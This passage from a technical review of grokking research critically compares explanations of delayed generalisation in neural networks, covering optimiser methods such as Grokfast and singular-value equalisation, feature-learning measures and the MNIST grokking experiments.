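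But lazy training cannot be the whole explanation, because the NTK also changed little under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which still eventually overtook Gauss-Newton on the photographs. The use of batches may matter more. Jiang and colleagues used the whole training set at every step in the addition and polynomial tasks, where preconditioning worked well, and used batches for the digits and the transformer, where it stalled. Overfitting to batches does not perfectly fit their digit runs, in which the training loss kept falling, but it would be easy to check by running those experiments on the full training set.

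### Amplifying slow gradients

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, try to speed up slow learning without computing any curvature. They record the gradient for each weight over the course of training and treat it as a signal that varies with time. Their method adds an amplified average of recent gradients to the current one:

$$\hat g_t = g_t + \lambda\,\mathrm{average}(g_{t-w+1},\dots,g_t)$$

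Here λ is the amplification strength, not an eigenvalue, and w is the number of steps in the average. With λ = 5 and w = 100, a gradient that stays constant for 100 steps becomes six times as large, while one that changes sign at every step is almost unaffected.

Lee and colleagues call the slowly changing part of the gradient its low-frequency component. They mean frequency over training time, whereas Zhou and colleagues mean how fast a function varies as its input changes. A wave such as sin 6x has a high input frequency, but if the network learns it slowly, its contribution to the gradient can push a weight in the same direction for thousands of steps, which makes that contribution low-frequency over training time. Grokfast's success is therefore not evidence that networks grok because they prefer low input frequencies.

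The main test used a two-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 97. The steps needed to reach 95 per cent validation accuracy were:

| Method | Steps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 39,890 | – |
| Grokfast throughout | 2,940 | 14 times |
| Grokfast from step 500 | 1,920 | 21 times |
| Grokfast throughout, with weight decay | 790 | 50 times |
| Slow gradients only, from step 500 | did not converge | – |

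The fifty-fold figure compares a run with both the filter and weight decay to a run with neither. The filter alone gives a 14-fold reduction. Weight decay at the same strength without the filter made training unstable. A version of the filter that uses less memory, by keeping a running average instead of storing 100 gradients, took 910 steps with weight decay.

In a model with fixed features, learning the slow modes faster cannot explain even a factor of 14. With λ = 5, the filter makes a steady gradient at most six times as large, so under gradient descent it could speed up a slow mode at most sixfold. Adam should not raise that limit, because it largely cancels any overall rescaling of the gradient. The filter must therefore have changed something else, perhaps the route the network took during training.

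The weights do suggest that Grokfast takes the network along a different route. After 500 steps, the network trained with Grokfast was about eight times as far from its initial weights as the ordinary network, but by the time it generalised it was 16 times closer to them. Lee and colleagues interpret this as reaching a different solution. If so, Grokfast's speed is weak evidence about what delayed the ordinary network. The filter also worked better when it began only after the network had fitted the training data, which suggests that its benefit does not come from speeding up the early fit.

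Grokfast's improvement does not carry over to every setting. *NeuralGrok* (2025) reports that stronger weight decay helped Grokfast on addition modulo 97, but with it the network failed to learn ac + bd − e modulo 7 in the same number of steps. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, trained fully connected networks on 30 per cent of an addition table and required near-perfect test accuracy over 100 consecutive steps. Tuned Grokfast took 372,100 steps on average, compared with 362,100 for the baseline and 27,200 with the best weight decay, but it succeeded in every run, whereas one of the five baseline runs failed.

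Kazanskii's own method reached the same standard in about 7,000 steps. It penalises variation in the hidden layers outside a small number of directions and does nothing to equalise learning rates, so the number of steps can fall fifty-fold without the modes becoming more equal. In transformers, however, the same penalty only roughly halved the time and often prevented wider models from generalising.

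### Equal steps within each layer

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, return to equal rates, but apply them to each layer's gradient. If a layer's gradient matrix is $G = USV^T$, where S contains the singular values, they replace it with

$$(GG^T)^{-1/2}G = UV^T$$

All the singular values become 1. Muon performs approximately the same operation on a running sum of gradients.

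Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob motivate the method with a linear classifier that has two input features. The label depends only on the first feature, and the second has a small variance ε. The training examples lie away from the boundary, so the classifier gets them right almost at once. But the test examples lie where a large initial weight on the second feature causes mistakes, and gradient descent takes a time of order 1/ε to remove that weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the weight needs about 10,000 steps to fall to a third of its initial value. They show that multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix makes this time independent of ε, which reduces it to about 10 steps in the example.

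This is a clear case of preconditioning removing a delay without any change in features. However, the proof is for preconditioning with the inverse covariance matrix, while the method used on networks replaces the gradient with $UV^T$. A linear classifier with one output has a gradient with a single singular value, so this replacement only rescales the whole gradient to length 1 and leaves the balance between the two features unchanged. The guarantee of equal rates therefore doesn't carry over to the method itself.

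The experiments nevertheless show large improvements over stochastic gradient descent. The modular addition networks had two layers and trained on half the addition table with cross-entropy loss and a little weight decay. In the parity tasks, the label depended on a few hidden bits in a longer list of bits. The results table gives epochs to 95 per cent accuracy. "Column scaling" divides each column of the gradient by that column's norm, but does not equalise the singular values.

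| Task | Gradient descent | Column scaling | Equal singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 79 | 10,099 | 863 | 222 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 5,392 | 328 | 116 |
| Addition modulo 127 | 3,293 | 133 | 62 |
| Parity, 2 of 400 bits | 7,873 | 520 | 109 |
| Parity, 3 of 100 bits | 1,784 | 120 | 115 |
| Parity, 4 of 50 bits | 5,273 | never | 254 |

Column scaling alone gives much of the gain on addition. Column scaling and equalising the singular values both keep the steps large when the gradient becomes small, as Adam does. Comparing the second method with plain gradient descent therefore measures the combined effect of equal singular values and larger late steps. On four-bit parity, though, equal singular values were clearly better, since column scaling never reached the threshold. Computing time also fell less than the number of epochs. For addition modulo 97, the time fell from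 157 seconds to 11, a factor of 14, while the number of epochs fell by a factor of 46.

Comparisons with Adam are more informative, because its steps already stay large. On multiplication modulo 97, a two-layer transformer needed 55,780 steps with Adam and 910 with Grokfast. Equalising the gradient's singular values in just one layer, then passing the result to Adam, took 1,170 steps, although training was very unstable. An approximate version that kept only the 36 strongest directions of the gradient took 980 steps and was stable. All three accelerated runs reached 100 per cent accuracy. A very similar transformer had stalled under Jiang and colleagues' preconditioning, so success depends heavily on which components a method equalises and how.

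The approximate version discards the weakest directions and still generalises quickly, which casts doubt on the idea that those directions delay generalisation. On handwritten digits, AdamW needed 43,100 steps to reach 85 per cent accuracy, Grokfast 1,800 and exact equalisation 700. The approximate version, keeping only the four strongest directions, needed 500. However, discarding too many directions can slow generalisation. On two-bit parity, keeping 40 directions took 42 epochs, fewer than the exact method, but keeping 10 took 2,586.

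Wang found a similar pattern in Muon, which makes the singular values more equal by applying a correction repeatedly. On addition modulo 97, networks first reached 95 per cent accuracy after 1,544 steps with one correction per update, 2,000 with three and 1,856 with the usual five. If uneven singular values were the main obstacle, more exact equalisation should have been faster. The extra corrections did help networks keep their accuracy. With only one, networks often fell back below 95 per cent and did not stay above it until step 3,136 on average.

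## Are features frozen before test accuracy rises?

Jiang and colleagues did not report how their networks' features changed during training, so their results do not show when lazy training ended. Other researchers have tracked features throughout runs that grok. Their measurements test a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features hardly change until test accuracy begins to rise.

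In Kumar and colleagues' account, the features can begin changing just before test accuracy rises or thousands of steps earlier. If they begin changing much earlier, the start of feature learning cannot by itself explain when accuracy jumps.

### A circuit that grows while test accuracy is flat

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network represents each number as an angle, so adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations. To score a possible answer c, it uses waves of the form

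$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each wave equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single wave, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998, which is barely lower, so the network adds up waves of several key frequencies. In the main run these were k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

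Nanda and colleagues trained this network on 30 per cent of the addition table, using AdamW with weight decay. They used the finished network's key frequencies to define two progress measures, which track change during training that does not show up in accuracy. For the *restricted loss*, they removed everything from the outputs except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. This measures how well the generalising circuit would do on its own. For the *excluded loss*, they removed only those waves and measured the loss on the training data. If the network relies on memorised answers, removing the waves barely raises this loss.

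| Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | low | rises | starts to fall | high |
| 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | falls suddenly |

The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs while the ordinary test loss stayed high. According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay in the last phase removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

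Accuracy can stay flat during such growth because the model gets a test input right only when the right answer scores higher than every other answer. Suppose the circuit's lead for the right answer grows steadily from 0 to 1, while memorisation gives some wrong answer a lead of between 0.75 and 0.9 on each test input. Test accuracy stays at zero for the first three quarters of the growth and is perfect after nine tenths. Pracher and colleagues similarly argue that even when the NTK's useful components strengthen smoothly, accuracy will jump if many test examples cross the decision boundary at a similar strength.

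The run is hard to reconcile with features that stay frozen until test accuracy rises. It is consistent with a switch to feature learning at around epoch 1,400, soon after the network had fitted its training data. However, both progress measures are based on the network's outputs, which can change without much change in the features. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the embeddings were in a few frequencies, and this rose sharply only in the last phase. That measure may understate earlier progress, because the embeddings do not look concentrated until the other frequencies fade, even while the circuit is growing.

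### When does the kernel change?

A more direct check is to compare a network with its linear approximation at the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues did this for the same kind of transformer, trained on modular addition with AdamW. The two losses soon separated, yet the transformer still grokked. In the student and teacher task, which also used AdamW, the approximation stayed close to the network until the loss had halved. Kumar and colleagues attribute the transformer's early divergence from its approximation to weight decay, and suggest that the adaptive optimiser may also have contributed, since the weight norm grew quickly at the start.

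This weakens the claim that the transformer grokked because it left the lazy regime late, but it does not show that useful features formed early. In a homogeneous network, scaling all the weights by the same factor multiplies the whole NTK by a constant. The network then departs from its original linear approximation, even though the relative importance of its features stays the same. In the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, weight decay shrinks the weights in this way throughout a long lazy phase.

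Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, used a measure that ignores such rescaling. For two kernel matrices it is

$$1-\frac{\langle K_1,K_2\rangle_F}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. If $K_2$ is four times $K_1$, the distance is zero. In networks that learned to classify images, the NTK moved well away from its initial state before test performance improved. This is stronger evidence against frozen features than the departure from the linear approximation, because the kernel's structure changed as well as its size.

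However, a kernel can move far from its starting point without getting closer to the features the task needs. In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues examined the NTK of a network whose labels depended on a few of its inputs. While the network was overfitting, the kernel's eigenfunctions represented spurious features that did not generalise. The leading eigenfunctions lined up with the relevant inputs only later. For modular addition, Lin (2025) found in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* that the leading eigenvectors of a trained network's NTK match the waves in its solution. Tracking that match is a better way to measure the learning of useful features than tracking how far the kernel has moved.

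Zheng and colleagues found that another measure, manifold capacity, rose rapidly at the same time as test performance when networks grokked. Manifold capacity describes how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds of points that a network's representations form, one cloud for each class. It did not rise sharply when networks generalised without delay. On this evidence, the features changed early but became much better at separating the classes only when the networks generalised.

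### Splitting the network in two

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues examined the strict account most thoroughly in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They write a network as

$$f(x) = W\varphi(x)$$

The encoder φ contains every layer except the last and turns an input into a list of features. The readout W is the last layer, which turns those features into scores for the possible answers. One proposal is that the readout quickly adapts to the training examples while the encoder improves slowly throughout training.

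Their main measure of the encoder is the *critical dimension*, which is inversely related to manifold capacity. They project the features of two classes onto a random lower-dimensional space and check whether a linear classifier can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which the classifier succeeds at least half the time. A low value means the classes are separate in many directions at once.

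This is different from the accuracy of the best classifier. For example, if two clouds of points have centres 4 units apart horizontally and each has a horizontal standard deviation of 1, the best linear classifier is right 98 per cent of the time, however far the clouds spread vertically. If the clouds are first projected onto a line at 45 degrees, accuracy is 92 per cent when the vertical standard deviation is 1, but only 65 per cent when it is 5. A lower critical dimension therefore means that a readout does not have to find one special direction.

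To check that the measure tracks feature learning, Chou and colleagues repeated an experiment from *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025). The experiment used two-layer networks at five settings from lazy to rich. Critical dimension ranked all five correctly throughout training. The size of the weight change and the kernel's alignment with the labels sometimes gave the wrong order, and test accuracy barely distinguished the networks.

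One of their two further measures is a *linear probe*, a new readout trained with strong weight decay while the encoder is held fixed. If the probe does much better on test data than the network's own readout, the encoder has useful features that the network's readout is not using. They rely on this comparison mainly for a run on handwritten digits.

The other measure is *last-layer kernel alignment*. Let K contain the inner products φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) for n examples, and let Y contain their labels. The alignment is high when examples with the same label have similar features. Under idealised conditions, including squared error and balanced classes, it is proportional (apart from a normalising factor) to the speed at which a new readout starting from zero would begin to reduce its loss ℓ:

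$$-\frac{d\ell}{dt}\bigg|_{t=0} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(YKY^{T}\right)$$

Chou and colleagues compute the alignment separately on training and test examples. They interpret a higher value on the training examples as a sign that the readout is learning in a direction that favours those examples.

### How much changes before grokking begins?

They applied these measures to three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining two rearrangements of five objects, and sparse parity, in which the label depends on 3 of 40 inputs. For each task they trained a fully connected network and a transformer, with three random seeds each. They counted grokking as starting when test accuracy exceeded 5 per cent of its eventual maximum, or 60 per cent in the parity task, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

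If the features were frozen until test accuracy rose, almost none of the fall in critical dimension should come before that point. Across the six combinations, roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the fall on training data and roughly 5 to 50 per cent of the fall on test data came before grokking began.

The test figures matter more for generalisation, and the lower ones are only weak evidence against the strict account. Calling the earlier features frozen is a slight exaggeration if 95 per cent of the improvement comes after grokking starts, but plainly wrong if only 50 per cent does. The training figures show that the encoder changed early, but part of that change could be memorisation of training examples.

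These percentages may also understate the early progress, because the total includes improvement after the network has generalised. Suppose the critical dimension falls by 10 before grokking begins, by 10 while test accuracy rises and by 20 afterwards. The early fall is 25 per cent of the total, but half of the fall up to the point where the network has generalised. The figures are also averages over few runs, and the parity transformer clearly grokked with only one of its three seeds.

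The different measures may explain why Zheng and colleagues saw a sharp change in the encoder and Chou and colleagues a gradual one. For two classes, capacity is 2 divided by the critical dimension. If the critical dimension falls steadily from 40 to 4, capacity rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Halfway through the fall, when the critical dimension is 22, capacity is only 0.09, which is 9 per cent of the way through its rise. A steady fall in critical dimension can therefore look like a late jump in capacity. The tasks also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

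### Is the readout what favours the training examples?

The alignment was higher on training data than on test data before grokking began. In most cases the gap was largest after the network had fitted its training data but before grokking started, and it shrank as the network generalised. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout memorises before the encoder is ready.

The measure contains only the encoder's features and the labels, not the readout W, so it does not quite support that conclusion. If the encoder had kept its random initial features, training and test examples would have about the same alignment, apart from sampling noise. A large gap means the encoder itself has changed in ways that suit the training examples. This is good evidence against frozen features, but it also weakens the claim that the readout memorises while the encoder slowly learns to generalise. The gap fits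 better with the spurious features that Sanguino Baustiste and colleagues found during overfitting.

The encoder was probably doing more than memorising. In transformers trained on modular addition, changes in critical dimension on training and test data were strongly correlated over time, even at settings where training and test accuracy moved in opposite directions. However, correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes, so the encoder could still have improved much more on the training examples than on the test examples.

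Chou and colleagues also report that the gap was much smaller in networks that did not grok. But they usually changed several settings at once to stop the networks from grokking. The table gives each setting's value in the grokking run, followed by its value in the control where the two differ.

| Task and network | Output scale | Learning rate | Weight decay | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
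| Addition, fully connected | 1 → 0.005 | 0.0005 → 0.01 | 1 | 3,164 → 3,797 |
| Addition, transformer | 2 → 0.3 | 0.0005 → 0.0033 | 1 | 3,797 |
| Rearrangements, fully connected | 1 → 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 6,000 → 10,800 |
| Rearrangements, transformer | 1 → 0.1 | 0.001 → 0.01 | 1 → 0.01 | 5,760 → 10,800 |
| Parity, fully connected | 1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 1 | 0.01 | 1,200 → 5,000 |
| Parity, transformer | 1 | 0.001 → 0.0005 | 0.1 → 0.01 | 1,000 → 5,000 |

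Five of the six controls had more training data, which should narrow the gap between training and test data at any output scale. Only the addition transformer kept the same data and weight decay, but its control used a learning rate almost seven times as high, the same problem that Singh and colleagues identified in Kumar and colleagues' transformer sweep. The controls show that the gap accompanies grokking, but not that output scale or laziness causes it.

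### Were these networks lazy to begin with?

Chou and colleagues contradict themselves about the output scale. They write in one appendix that a large scale pushes a network into the rich regime and tends to produce grokking, and in another that it makes training lazy. The second statement is right for a factor that multiplies the whole output, as the condition of Chizat and colleagues implies.

The two appendices also scale the output differently. In the first, Chou and colleagues multiply only the last layer's initial weights. This also changes the balance between the layers, and weight decay can later undo the scaling. In the second, they multiply the outputs throughout training. The output-scale column alone therefore does not show how lazy each network was.

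A late switch from frozen to changing features does not explain these runs, even though it is uncertain whether the networks began in the lazy or the rich regime. If the networks that grokked began in the lazy regime, their features changed too early for the strict account. If they began in the rich regime, they grokked without the lazy start that Kumar and colleagues give as one of their three conditions. A strongly lazy start seems unlikely in most of them, because five of the six grokking set-ups used the ordinary output scale of 1.

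### Slow feature learning instead of none

The evidence better fits a weaker account, in which a network may start changing its features early but take a long time to develop the ones it needs, because its initial features and weights slow this process. Lyle and colleagues already describe the lazy-to-rich account in roughly this way, as a fast fit followed by a much slower reorganisation of features. The weaker account also fits their experiment in which networks generalised soon after a rise in the learning rate.

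If this version is right and the delay is the time needed to form suitable features, pushing the network towards those features should shorten it. Howe (2026) tested this in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, using a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the addition table modulo 97. Howe added a second loss that pulls together the internal representations of examples in the same group and pushes different groups apart. Howe grouped the number pairs by sum, by difference or at random, and trained for up to 50,000 epochs per run.

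| Grouping in the second loss | Runs that generalised | Median epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| No second loss | 10 of 10 | 19,950 |
| Same sum, weakest setting | 8 of 10 | 28,725 |
| Same sum, middle setting | 6 of 10 | 33,325 |
| Same sum, strongest setting | 8 of 10 | 24,400 |
| Same difference, all settings | 14 of 15 | 25,200 |
| Random, all settings | 0 of 20 | – |

Random groups contrast sharply with the other two because they force the network to memorise. A network can represent differences with the same waves it needs for sums, so grouping by difference does not prevent it from learning the general solution. Howe also found that test examples with the same answer began to cluster inside the network before accuracy jumped, which is evidence that the features themselves change early.

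The table does not support Howe's strong conclusion that the delay *is* the time needed to form the right structure. The experiment shows more clearly that the wrong features can prevent generalisation than that the right ones bring it forward. Grouping by the correct sum made generalisation less reliable than using no second loss, and the median run was slower at every setting. At the strongest setting, six of the ten runs were faster than the ordinary run with the same seed, the best by a factor of 2.75. Howe attributes the failures to a side effect, a doubling or tripling of the weight norm, which is plausible because ordinary networks forced to follow the same growth in norm failed in all 15 runs. But the largest speed-up in the study, a median factor of 8.6, came from holding the norm down, so it provides little evidence about the features.

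The weaker account is also harder to distinguish from its rivals. Varma and colleagues likewise assume that a generalising circuit grows slowly beside one that memorises, so both accounts predict that restricted loss falls during the plateau and that features improve before accuracy does. Kumar and colleagues differ in attributing the slowness to a lazy start with features that suit the task badly. Their polynomial experiments support this explanation well. For transformers, a useful test would vary the output scale while holding the learning rate and weight decay fixed, and measure the critical dimension on test data. If laziness causes the slowness, a larger scale should slow the fall in critical dimension from the beginning of training.

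## Why do rival explanations all fit the same MNIST experiment?

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. Networks normally learn to classify them without a noticeable delay, but Liu and colleagues made a network grok on MNIST. Supporters of several other explanations have since rerun the experiment and cited it as evidence for their own accounts.

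### The recipe

Liu and colleagues trained on a random 1,000 of the 60,000 images and enlarged all the initial weights by a constant factor. Their setup was otherwise conventional: a three-layer network with 200 neurons per hidden layer, squared error, and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. The network fitted its training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. There was no delay when the initial weights were the usual size, and with enough data the delay shrank or vanished even when they were enlarged.

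One explanation is that generalisation is delayed because weight decay takes time to reduce the weight norm. When the weights started at nine times their usual size, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay for strengths between about 0.1 and 1. At a decay of 0.1, the weights would take about 22,000 steps to shrink to their usual size.

The pattern failed when weight decay was very strong or very weak. Very strong decay disrupted training, and with very weak decay the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues suggest that implicit regularisation may explain the earlier generalisation.

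They also concede that the recipe seems a bit artificial, and explain why grokking on MNIST requires it. Raw pixels are already a good representation of digits, so learning a better one might raise test accuracy only from 95 to 100 per cent, whereas in modular addition it raises accuracy from chance level to 100 per cent.

### A delay without weight decay

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with weights eight times the usual size and no explicit weight decay, and the network still generalised late. Late generalisation therefore doesn't require weight decay here either. The weight norm could still matter, because ordinary training steps also change it.

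Frequencies were measured along the direction in which the images vary most. Before training, the spectrum of the network's output was far larger than that of the labels. By epoch 2,668 the two matched on the training images but not on the full dataset. By epoch 99,383 the match on the full dataset had improved, and so had test accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that large initial weights reverse the usual spectral bias, so the network fits high frequencies first. Many of these are aliases produced by the small sample. With ordinary initial weights, the network fits low frequencies first, and these are similar in the sample and the full dataset.

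This is the opposite of their sine experiment, in which the false frequency was the low one. The principle behind both results is that a network generalises late if it prefers frequencies on which its training sample is misleading. This principle covers more cases, but it is harder to refute unless someone measures the network's frequency preference separately from the delay in generalisation.

The spectra also have a simpler interpretation. Enlarged weights give the network a large random output before training starts. To fit the 1,000 training images, the network has to cancel this output on them, but not on other images. The spectra would then match on the training images and differ elsewhere, regardless of any bias towards particular frequencies.

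### The same initial weights with a smaller output

Kumar and colleagues kept the enlarged initial weights and reduced the output scale. The delay shrank steadily and vanished at a scale of 0.0001. They conclude that large initial weights cause grokking by making training lazy.

A high initial norm is therefore not enough to cause the delay. In a three-layer network without bias terms, multiplying the weights by eight multiplies the output by 512. An output scale of 0.0001 more than cancels this, so the network starts with the same outputs as one whose weights are about 0.37 times the usual size.

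The cause of the delay is less clear from this run. Kumar and colleagues say they subtract the initial output in their experiments, which would rule out a leftover random output as the cause. But their rule divides the learning rate by the square of the output scale, so a scale of 0.0001 would multiply the learning rate by 100 million. If they applied any version of that rule with the recipe's AdamW optimiser, the learning rate could explain part of the result, as in their transformer sweep.

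### The cross-entropy version

A reviewer suspected that the MNIST result depended on squared error, so Liu and colleagues tried cross-entropy. They had to make the weights 100 times larger and cut the training set to 200 images. Test accuracy rose early to between 30 and 40 per cent, stayed there for a long time, and then reached about 75 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues also used 200 images and weights enlarged 100 times. Their networks' test accuracy levelled off at about 55 per cent before rising to 75, and they could not reproduce the late rise with more data. The training loss was zero to within the computer's precision. Gradient descent, Adam and a preconditioned method behaved alike. They infer that the networks generalised only because weight decay shrank the weights.

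Taken literally, this can't be quite right. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, so shrinking all its weights equally cannot change its accuracy. Bias terms make this inexact, but there is no obvious reason their effect would correct a fifth of the test images.

More probably, shrinking the weights allowed training to resume. Suppose the right answer's score leads by 1,000,000. In a three-layer network, shrinking the weights by a factor of 39 cuts that lead to 17, roughly the point where single precision stops rounding the right answer's gradient to zero. Even before then, the wrong answers can keep tiny gradients, which Adam turns into larger steps. If so, the run resembles the case described by the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, in which weight decay ends a lazy phase. This could be tested by taking a network from the plateau, shrinking all its weights equally without training,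 and measuring its test accuracy again.

The weight norm behaves differently with squared-error loss. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks with this loss from weights eight times the usual size, the norm rose, fell or stayed level depending on the optimiser, but the networks generalised late in each case. The choice of loss therefore affects whether the MNIST experiment seems to support the weight-norm explanation.

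### One change, several consequences

The explanations are hard to separate because enlarging the weights changes several quantities at once. For a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, weights eight times as large have these effects:

| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Weight norm | 8 times as large |
| Random output before training | 512 times as large |
| Relative weight change needed to move an output by a fixed amount | 512 times smaller |
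| Relative size of a typical Adam step | 8 times smaller |

Each row suits a different explanation. Liu and colleagues point to the weight norm. The third row leads Kumar and colleagues to expect lazy training, since the weights hardly have to move. The last row fits Lyle and colleagues' argument that large weights slow feature learning by making each step relatively small.

The second row complicates the third because the network also has to cancel its random initial output. Once that output is much larger than the labels, enlarging the weights further makes training hardly any lazier, unless the experimenter subtracts the initial output.

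The random output may also explain the apparent change in frequency preference. In this kind of network, enlarging the weights only rescales the initial NTK, so low frequencies keep the same relative advantage under gradient flow. But the error now consists mostly of the random output, whose high-frequency part can be much larger than the labels and remain visible long after the network has removed the low-frequency part. Zhou and colleagues used Adam, which does not follow gradient flow, so the preference could still have changed.

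Few of the published comparisons change only one setting:

| Comparison | Intended change | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, weights 9 times as large | Weight decay | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues, enlarged weights | Number of training images | None reported |
| Zhou and colleagues, weights 8 times as large or usual | Initial weights | Adam replaced by stochastic gradient descent; learning rate 20 times as high |
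| Kumar and colleagues, enlarged weights | Output scale | Possibly learning rate |
| Jiang and colleagues, cross-entropy | Optimiser | Learning rate 10 times as high for the preconditioned method |

Changing only one setting can still affect several mechanisms. Stronger weight decay lowers the weight norm, reduces the network's output and makes later Adam steps relatively larger, so it should shorten the delay under all of these accounts. A more informative experiment would keep the enlarged weights, subtract the initial output, and then vary the output scale and the relative step size separately.

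### Is the MNIST delay spurious?

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues conclude in *Two Speeds of Learning* that the MNIST case is not genuine grokking. They trained on 1,000 images for 200,000 epochs, with weights six times the usual size and a weight decay of 0.0002. Before test accuracy rose, the accuracy of a linear probe fell and the critical dimension increased, both signs that the features had got worse. The network's own readout also had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the probe, which suggests that the readout was overfitting.

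This finding differs from their results on modular addition, permutations and parity, where the critical dimension fell before test accuracy improved. It is also evidence against a strictly lazy-training explanation of grokking on MNIST. The critical dimension does not depend on the overall size of the features, so larger weights alone do not explain the finding.

Their settings also create a problem for the weight-norm explanation. With a batch size of 200, the run lasted a million steps, during which weight decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 18 per cent. Chou and colleagues say the recipe needs weights more than four times the usual size. Decay alone would take about two million steps to bring the weights down to four times the usual size and nine million to bring them back to normal. Something else must have ended most of the delay, perhaps the ordinary training steps.

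Their comparison with a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) is weaker. They note that the network ended at about 80 per cent test accuracy, while a support vector machine can easily reach nearly 98 per cent "on the same task". They give no source for that figure and do not say how many training images it assumes. Scores near 98 per cent are typical of training on all 60,000 images, so that figure is a poor benchmark for a network trained on 1,000. A fairer comparison would be with a support vector machine, or the same network started from ordinary weights, trained on the same 1,000 images.

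Their control also changed too many things at once. To show that the delay and the warning signs disappear under standard training, they returned the weights to their usual size, but they also increased the training set to 10,000 images and ran for 50,000 steps instead of a million. Liu and colleagues had found that more data can remove the delay even when the weights are enlarged. The control therefore shows that the combination of settings is responsible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the enlarged weights.

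"Spurious" is also a confusing word for the result, because the delay is real. The network fitted its training data long before its test accuracy improved. Chou and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that features develop differently on MNIST than on the algorithmic tasks. If so, an explanation that works for MNIST may not apply to modular addition, and vice versa.

### Does grokking occur outside such experiments?

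Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking rarely if ever appears in practical applications, and that an explanation of it is valuable mainly if it improves the understanding of neural networks in general.

Their evidence is that grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the datasets get larger. They write that attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed, and that researchers had produced it on other kinds of data only by greatly enlarging the initial weights. They add that the choice of metric can make the effect look more dramatic than it is.

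The claim about enlarged weights is slightly too strong, because the polynomial regression of Kumar and colleagues uses neither an algorithmic dataset nor unusually large weights. But they deliberately chose an artificial problem poorly suited to the initial features, so the result does little to show that grokking matters in practice. Liu and colleagues used real data in their film-review and molecule experiments, but their initial weights were six and three times the usual size, respectively.

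Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an absurd theory to show that a good fit can be weak evidence for an explanation. They rounded a network's weights, counted the primes among them, and showed that the count tracked test performance during both grokking and double descent. They call such an account a narrow ad hoc hypothesis because it describes the case it was fitted to but is unlikely to help elsewhere. A broad explanatory theory makes predictions about other networks and tasks.

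In the MNIST experiment, the norm, the output and the features all change over the same long run, so a quantity that changes when test accuracy improves is not necessarily the cause. The explanations in this debate are better than the prime-number theory because each suggests an intervention, such as changing the weight decay or the output scale, but these interventions overlap.

Researchers still need to settle which explanation is correct, though, because a wrong one can also lead to a helpful method. For example, Jeffares and van der Schaar cite the stable softmax of Prieto and colleagues as a benefit of grokking research, and it may be useful whether or not rounding errors cause the delay in most networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar also ask researchers to compare rival theories more directly, and the MNIST literature would benefit from such comparisons.

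Whether grokking is rare in practice depends partly on what counts as grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar acknowledge work in which robustness to inputs designed to cause errors, or performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, kept improving after ordinary validation performance levelled off. This is delayed generalisation on a harder test, similar to the behaviour of Vedantam and colleagues' linear classifier, which did well on ordinary test points long before it did well near the boundary. It is not grokking in the original sense, where the training and test examples come from the same table.

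Large language models have less opportunity to grok in that original sense because developers train them on so much text that they encounter much of it only once or a few times. The loss on a new batch of text is then almost a test loss, so test performance is unlikely to lag long behind training performance. In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported no clear signs of grokking in large language models. They suggested that the best representation of language may be too messy for a sharp improvement, and that a pretrained model doesn't have to learn its representations from scratch on later tasks.

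An average loss could still hide grokking on a small part of the data. Suppose 1 per cent of the test examples depend on a rule the model learns late, and their loss then falls from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.05, which is easy to miss if the loss on the other examples is also falling. The lack of visible grokking in large models' overall loss curves is therefore only weak evidence that it never happens in them. A better test would compare, throughout training, a model's loss on examples it sees repeatedly with its loss on new examples of the same kind.
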